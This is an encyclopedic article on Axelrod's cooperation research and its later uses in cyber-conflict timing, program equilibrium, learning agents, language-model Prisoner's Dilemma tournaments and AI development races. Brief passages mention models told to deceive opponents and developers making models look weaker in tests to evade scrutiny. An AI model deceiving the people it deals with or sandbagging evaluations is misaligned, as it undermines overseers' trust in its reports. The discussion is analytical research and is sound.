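| An agent punishes a defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |
| An agent punishes someone who let a defection pass (second version only) | −9 for the one who let it pass, −2 for the punisher |

After every four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with occasional random changes.

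Punishment can deter defectors in this game. If each of the 19 other agents has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a defection and always punishes what it sees, a defector gains 3 points but loses an average of 19 × 0.1 × 9 = 17.1. But punishers lose 2 points each time and get nothing in return, so less vengeful agents tend to outscore them. As vengefulness declines, defecting becomes profitable again. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different kinds of outcome. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the end.

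He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a violation. An agent that sees a defection and does not punish it now risks punishment from any of the 18 agents other than itself and the defector. With the same 10 per cent chance of being seen and a fully vengeful population, an agent that fails to punish a defection loses 18 × 0.1 × 9 = 16.2 points on average, while one that punishes it loses 2. The norm became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

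Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations were too few and too short. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions of his model and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed without metanorms, as Axelrod had expected. With metanorms, it was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run too.

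The norm begins to collapse because it works so well. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when others are very unlikely to see it, and then others are also unlikely to notice a failure to punish. If the chance of being seen is 1 per cent, an agent that lets a defection pass expects to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Vengefulness therefore declines, which makes it still safer not to punish, and eventually boldness rises. For the same reason, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 points made the norm last in almost all runs. More agents were tempted to defect, so there were more occasions to catch and punish agents that let a defection pass.

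Galan and Izquierdo argue that a generation in the model does not represent any set amount of real time, so a run of a million generations need not imply a society that keeps the same rules for that many human generations. For them, the important question is whether metanorms can sustain a norm or only delay its collapse. Some of their results do not depend on very long runs. The norm collapsed quickly when they divided both the cost and the severity of punishing non-punishers by ten. They consider these payoffs more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who fail to complain about the lateness. The norm also collapsed quickly when they chose parents by repeatedly picking two agents at random and copying the one with the higher score.

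Axelrod had also assumed that a single trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them. If agents could do one without the other, those who obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would have an advantage. The 1986 runs therefore show that metanorms can support a norm for a while, under rather special assumptions. Galan and Izquierdo did not mean this as a criticism of Axelrod, who could not have done so much computing in 1986. Axelrod had also discussed other supports for norms, including law, reputation and internalisation (coming to feel bad about breaking a norm).

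### Culture, tags and ethnocentrism

*The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) collected seven of Axelrod's articles, including those on noise, evolved strategies and norms. In another, Axelrod and Scott Bennett modelled how countries or companies sort themselves into rival blocs according to whom they like and dislike, and tested the model on the alliances of the Second World War. Reviewing the book in *Foreign Affairs*, Francis Fukuyama objected that international politics has a few very complex actors, not many simple ones.

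The book's last model explains how cultural differences can survive even though people who interact become more alike. Each agent on a grid has a list of cultural features, such as language and religion. Neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features they have in common, and when they do, one copies a feature from the other. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so the map settles into several regions, each uniform inside and completely different from those next to it. However, Konstantin Klemm and colleagues showed in 2003 that if features also occasionally change at random, a single culture eventually takes over the whole map.

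Axelrod and Michael Cohen, a Michigan colleague, turned this kind of work into advice for managers and designers in *Harnessing Complexity* (2000). They suggested that people who cannot predict a complex system can still influence it by deciding how much variety to allow, who should interact with whom, and what to copy or discard.

In 2001 Rick Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reported in *Nature* that cooperation could evolve without any reciprocity. Each agent in their model had a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1. An agent helped a randomly chosen partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical tags had to help each other. When they allowed agents to refuse help even to those with identical tags, cooperation disappeared.

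Axelrod and Ross Hammond published a model of ethnocentrism in 2006. Each agent carries one of four group tags and plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour, without remembering earlier games. An agent may cooperate with everyone, with nobody, only with its own group or only with outsiders. About three quarters of the agents ended up cooperating only with their own group. Offspring live next to their parents and inherit their tag and strategy, so a neighbour with the same tag is probably a relative who will also cooperate.

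Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009), in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, reproduced the original model and then moved it from a grid to networks in which a few agents have many more connections than the rest. They found that the spread of favouritism towards one's own group depended strongly on the shape of the network. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) describes a version in which agents can move and can also judge a neighbour by their last encounter instead of by its tag. The more the agents moved, the less ethnocentric the population became. Favouritism is thus likely when people stay close to their relatives and know strangers only by a label, but the model does not make it inevitable.

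### When to use a cyber weapon

A government that finds an unknown flaw in a rival's software can exploit it now or save it for a crisis. Exploiting the flaw may reveal it, but if the government waits, someone else may find it and the rival may repair it. Axelrod had modeled a similar choice in "The Rational Timing of Surprise" (1979). A double agent, for example, may be able to deceive the enemy only once, and the enemy may unmask the agent before the best moment comes. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev adapted that model to ways of breaking into computer systems for espionage or sabotage.

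Suppose the owner of such a weapon decides once a year whether to use it. The owner knows the current stakes, meaning the gain from using the weapon this year, but only the odds of different stakes in later years. Stealth (S) is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the owner does not. (These are not the payoffs S and P of the Prisoner's Dilemma.) As in the repeated game, w discounts later gains, here by the year. V is the expected value of having a working weapon before the owner knows the year's stakes.

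Using the weapon yields the current stakes plus wSV, the discounted value of perhaps still having it next year. Waiting yields wPV. The owner should therefore use the weapon when the stakes reach w(P − S)V, the future value given up by acting now.

V itself depends on how the owner behaves, so one has to compare policies. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach a chosen threshold and G the average stakes when they do. Then V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, which gives

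V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the owner does best by waiting for stakes of at least 3. Then q is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V = 3/0.64 = 4.69. Using the weapon at the first opportunity gives 4.27, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.70. The table compares this weapon with a more persistent one and a stealthier one.

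| Persistence P | Stealth S | Best V | w(P − S)V | Use when the stakes are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 2.53 | 3 or more |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 5.18 | 3.50 | 4 or more |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 9.46 | 0.85 | anything (use it at once) |

Persistence and stealth both make a weapon more valuable, but persistence favors waiting for a better occasion, while stealth favors earlier use because the owner loses little by using the weapon. The distribution of stakes also affects timing. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the first weapon in the table should wait for 16 or 32, and so would use it in about one year out of three instead of two out of three. Criminals who exploit stolen credit cards gain nothing by waiting, because the stakes are much the same every day.

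Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four historical cases:

- **Stuxnet.** This computer worm disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have repaired, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the attackers had high stakes in delaying Iran's nuclear programme. The model recommends early use in such a case.
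- **Saudi Aramco.** Shortly after Stuxnet came to light, Iran attacked the Saudi oil company and hit 30,000 workstations. The attack was not stealthy, and the company completed its clean-up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders saw high stakes in showing quickly that they were not passive.
- **Chinese espionage.** The Chinese army kept spying on American companies even when the stakes were moderate and vigilant targets often noticed. It may have expected its methods to become obsolete soon, or to stay hidden from less careful targets.
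- **Rare earths.** In 2010 China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped supplying them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere. This was economic pressure and not a cyber attack, but it had the same structure, with high persistence and low stealth. Axelrod and Iliev think that China should have waited for a more important occasion.

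These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured the stakes, and for Aramco and the espionage campaign, Axelrod and Iliev partly inferred the attackers' beliefs from their actions. An analyst with enough freedom to choose the stakes afterwards can fit the model to almost any timing. The rare-earths case is more informative because Axelrod and Iliev judged that the decision did not fit the model.

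The model is more useful for working out how a change in technology would change the incentives. When more people search for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find a flaw that one government is keeping secret, so the flaw's persistence falls. In the example above, with stealth at 0.2, the threshold drops from 4 to 2 when persistence falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that a flourishing market in unknown flaws would lead governments to use their weapons sooner and over smaller matters. The reasoning does not depend on who finds the flaws, so it also applies to flaws found by AI.

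Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that, within three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two major web browsers, which would put persistence close to 1. They also warned defenders not to judge their safety by the attacks they see in quiet times, since a rival may be saving its best weapons for a crisis. The model treats the decision as one government's problem and leaves out the rival's own choices. Axelrod and Iliev left deterrence and retaliation to later research.

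### Cyber talks and the limits of reciprocity

Axelrod estimated that strategists took 15 years to understand nuclear weapons, and he hoped they would understand cyber conflict faster, according to The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*. One of his methods was to look for historical parallels, as he had done with the rare-earths dispute. In "A Repertory of Cyber Analogies" (2014), he encouraged policymakers to consider a wide range of parallels rather than rely on one or two familiar ones. For example, a comparison with Pearl Harbor suggests a sudden, devastating attack, while a comparison with economic sanctions suggests slower, more selective pressure.

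Axelrod also discussed cyber conflict with Chinese and other participants. His curriculum vitae lists a Brookings Institution project on cybersecurity and relations between the United States and China from 2010 to 2012, and a roundtable on the military aspects of cyber stability from 2016 to 2020. His practical work also included meetings with Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel and leaders of Hamas, which Hofstadter describes in his foreword to the memoir.

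Axelrod drew two lessons from this work that limit his earlier advice. The first is that reciprocity fails when one side means to destroy the other. That side does not prefer mutual cooperation to mutual harm, so the conflict is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a longer shadow of the future does not help. He also came to think that third parties were unlikely to enforce norms of conduct in cyberspace. A government that punishes an attack on another country takes on the burden and risk of a quarrel with the attacker, and it may not be sure who the attacker was.

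## Uses in AI research and in the debate on AI races, 2004–2026

### Programs that read each other's code

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could see only each other's moves, so cooperation depended on repeated meetings. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once if they can read each other's code beforehand.

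Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text and then chooses a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and earn 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz called such a stable outcome a program equilibrium. The punishment for defecting comes in the same game, so players can cooperate without expecting to meet again.

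He also proved a counterpart to the folk theorem. Programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure against opponents determined to punish it. As with the folk theorem, these combinations include lopsided ones, and the proof does not establish which one the players will choose.

The exact-copy program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two versions that defect against each other even though they differ only in a comment, which has no effect on how a program runs. Two people who coded the same idea differently would do no better than if their programs always defected.

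A more flexible program might run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this problem by using proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's text, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

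Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's move depends on the other's. Let X be the claim that both cooperate. If a proof of X exists, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and X is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the proof system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove such a statement can also prove X. A proof of X therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

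FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate, and no defector can exploit them as long as the proof system proves only true statements. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could earn 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators.

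These results assume an unlimited search for proofs, which no real program can carry out. Later work showed that two programs of FairBot's type still cooperate with a limited search if they can search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

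Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler solution that closely resembles tit for tat. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends once one cooperates outright, and each program up the chain copies that move. A constant defector earns an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs treat opponents that act alike in the same way, even if their code differs.

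Language models can now write programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had copies of Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-move game and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to deceive the opponent where that would help. These copies wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

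### Agents that learn

Many AI systems learn by trial and error instead of following a written strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system does more of whatever has earned it points. Two such learners tend to end up defecting if each treats the other's behaviour as fixed. When the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. Reciprocity earns more than defection only against a player who responds to it, and at first neither learner does. Cooperation fell at the start of Axelrod's evolutionary runs for the same reason.

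In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied cooperation in small video games, which they called sequential social dilemmas, instead of in a table of payoffs. Agents in these games have to learn how to cooperate over many steps rather than choose to do so in a single move. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. They learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to fire often when apples were scarce. In another, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture. Agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game, where aggression was the harder skill, but hunted together more in the wolf game, where teamwork was harder. The Prisoner's Dilemma cannot show this difference because its two moves are equally easy to make.

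In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues found a way for learners to arrive at reciprocity. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to raise its score against the other player's current strategy. Theirs raised its score against the strategy the other player would have after that player's next learning step. Such a learner can discover that rewarding cooperation teaches the other to cooperate. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two of these learners arrived at something close to tit for tat, while ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. The researchers had not programmed in reciprocity, but they had built in the assumption that the other player was learning by a particular method.

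Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues described the Bayesian Reciprocator in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It values another player's payoff to the extent that it believes the other values payoffs in the same way, and it updates this belief from the other player's moves. Because it responds to what a move suggests about the other player and not to the move alone, it can cope with games that are never the same twice. It outcompeted tit for tat and other simple strategies in evolutionary simulations, and sustained cooperation under a wider range of noise.

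Two reports have since placed such work in a broader research programme. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues (2020), groups the abilities that agents need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Reciprocity depends mainly on understanding what the other agent has done, while program equilibrium is a form of commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), lists conflict, failures of coordination and collusion among the main dangers. Axelrod had addressed collusion in his 1984 advice to regulators on price-fixing.

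### Tournaments between language models

Language models can play the game without anyone writing a strategy for them. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, July 2025) reported seven tournaments in which models played against each other and against classic strategies. Most had 24 players: ten classic strategies and two language models, with two copies of each. After every round robin, strategies that had scored well gained copies at the expense of the others.

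Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models how likely the game was to end after each move. The table gives the results for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending | w | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini's points per move | GPT-4o mini's points per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% | 2.72 | 2.66 |
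| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% | 2.21 | 2.17 |

Axelrod calculated that tit for tat is collectively stable only if w is at least two thirds, so Gemini was right to stop cooperating in the shortest games. Gemini's population grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. However, their scores were close, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Neither model dominated the classic strategies. In the six tournaments with the full field, the language models ranked between fourth and ninth by points per move. In the seventh, Claude 3 Haiku joined the two newer models, and all three cooperated on more than 92 per cent of moves.

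In September 2025, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani tested language models against 240 classic strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They reported that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies and were nice, quick to retaliate and generous. This is the weakest of the four studies. The main text does not name the models, and one of the measures is the number of games won, on which tit for tat would do very badly. Singh and colleagues also compared the models with ten people when an opponent changed strategy in mid-game. They state in one place that the models adapted more slowly than the people and in another that the models adapted faster.

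Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, worked out the models' strategies directly by asking each model 50 times what it would do on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous move. They called the moves L and R and avoided the usual language of the game. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to defection. GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection. Llama 3.3 cooperated after about a quarter of the defections against it. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after the other player had exploited it, and cooperated even after mutual defection.

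Pal and colleagues then calculated how these strategies would score against each other in 15 versions of the game, and Claude's came first in 12. The small, mostly cooperative field suited Claude's strategy. It would cooperate on every other move against a constant defector, a weakness it shares with win-stay, lose-shift. Claude's and Llama's strategies also did not depend on how likely the game was to end, even when the chance was one half after each move. In games with a known length of exactly ten moves, only GPT-5 defected on the last move, and no model defected earlier.

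One added sentence could completely change a model's strategy. Four of the five models always defected when told to try to get more points than the other agent, and four always cooperated when told to "be a saint".

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) had four newer models each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies as code. Simulated populations of 12 players then drew on these strategies, and successful types replaced unsuccessful ones until only one type was left. When the three types started in equal numbers and there was no noise, the aggressive type took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, always less than the one third expected by chance. This shows that the models wrote better cooperative strategies than aggressive ones, but it does not show which kind they would choose.

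The wording of the request also affected the results here. Zúñiga Bolívar used a plain request, one that disguised the game as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation, and one in which the model criticised and rewrote its first attempt. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over when it started with eight of the 12 players, so chance alone would give 67 per cent.

| Model | Plain request | Disguised game | Rewritten strategy |
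|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Noise made aggressive takeovers even more common. When one move in ten went wrong, the aggressive type took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs from the same starting point.

### Have the models just read about tit for tat?

Language models are trained on text that includes Axelrod's work and decades of commentary on it, so they might cooperate by reproducing the standard advice for a familiar game. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave three reasons to think that the models reason about the game instead. The models faced new opponents and uncertain endings, they played in different styles although they were presumably trained on the same literature, and the explanations they generated for their moves often matched what they did.

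Gemini's switch to defection in short games suggests that it was not repeating one memorised strategy. Differences between models are weaker evidence, because two models can recall the same literature and still differ if their developers trained them differently. One of Gemini's explanations suggests instead that it was repeating memorised advice. In a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each move, Gemini wrongly estimated that play would last about four moves, when the average was 1.33. It then made the poor decision to cooperate, and supported it with the standard praise of tit for tat as nice, retaliatory and forgiving.

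Disguising the game is a better test. In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, the disguise helped the aggressive type in all four models, as expected if the models had been drawing on what they had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. This result is not conclusive, because presenting the game as a story about trade also introduces other ideas.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether 12 smaller models responded to features of the game that should matter and ignored those that should not. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model and 40 in another. Three of ten models defected in the final round even when they had no incentive to, which looks like a habit picked up from accounts of human experiments. None of the 12 had an average cooperation rate within the human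 range of 20 to 50 per cent.

Models can, however, understand a strategy without recognising its name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten moves with a player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Prior reading therefore does not explain everything the models can do. But it makes their cooperation in a famous game poor evidence of how they would behave in an unfamiliar one, especially when a change of wording can reverse that cooperation.

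### Races between AI developers

Axelrod applied his ideas about rivalry to nuclear arms, trade and cyber weapons. Other writers have extended them to companies and countries that compete to build advanced AI. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied them to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies might all prefer that everyone take time over safety, but one that slows down alone may lose business to a less careful rival.

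A company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability p does better by cooperating if pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, this is never true. Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term: more trust (a higher p), more to gain from mutual cooperation (R), less to lose from cooperating alone (S), less to gain from defecting alone (T) and more to lose if everyone defects (P). If strict safety standards lowered T from 5 to 2, for example, cooperating would be the better choice whenever p was above one half. They also recommended more outside scrutiny of AI development, which would help companies see whether their rivals were keeping their commitments.

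Companies that deal with each other for years could also rely on reciprocity, but the analogy with the repeated game has several weaknesses. The most serious is that one side might gain a lead so large that the others could no longer retaliate. With Axelrod's payoffs and w at 0.9, steady cooperation against tit for tat is worth 30 points, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. A 1 per cent chance of a decisive lead worth 100 points would be enough to make defecting the better choice. If the other side responded by defecting forever, the chance would have to be about 18 per cent. Harsher retaliation deters better, but it also makes mistakes far more damaging.

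Defection may also be hard to detect. A company could train a more capable model in secret or make its models look weaker in tests than they are. A player who defects once against tit for tat gains 2 points and, if the other side notices, loses 3 on the next move. With w at 0.9, defecting once raises the player's expected score unless the chance of detection is at least 2/(0.9 × 3), or 74 per cent. Inspectors would need a higher detection rate if secrecy also offered a chance of a decisive lead.

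With more than two developers, it is harder to retaliate against only the one that broke an agreement. A company that responds by speeding up its own work also puts pressure on those that kept the agreement. Companies might do better to withhold something from the offender alone, such as shared safety research, as countries withhold concessions under trade rules. An agreement between two companies would also leave other developers free to overtake them both.

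A race to build AI may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. If developers believe that by racing ahead they would probably lose control of what they build, then winning the race alone (T) is worth less to them than mutual restraint (R), and each will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. But a government that expects the winner to dominate its rivals sees the other side's restraint as an opportunity to get ahead. Inspections can reassure developers in the first case, but in the second they would have to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead before the others could respond.
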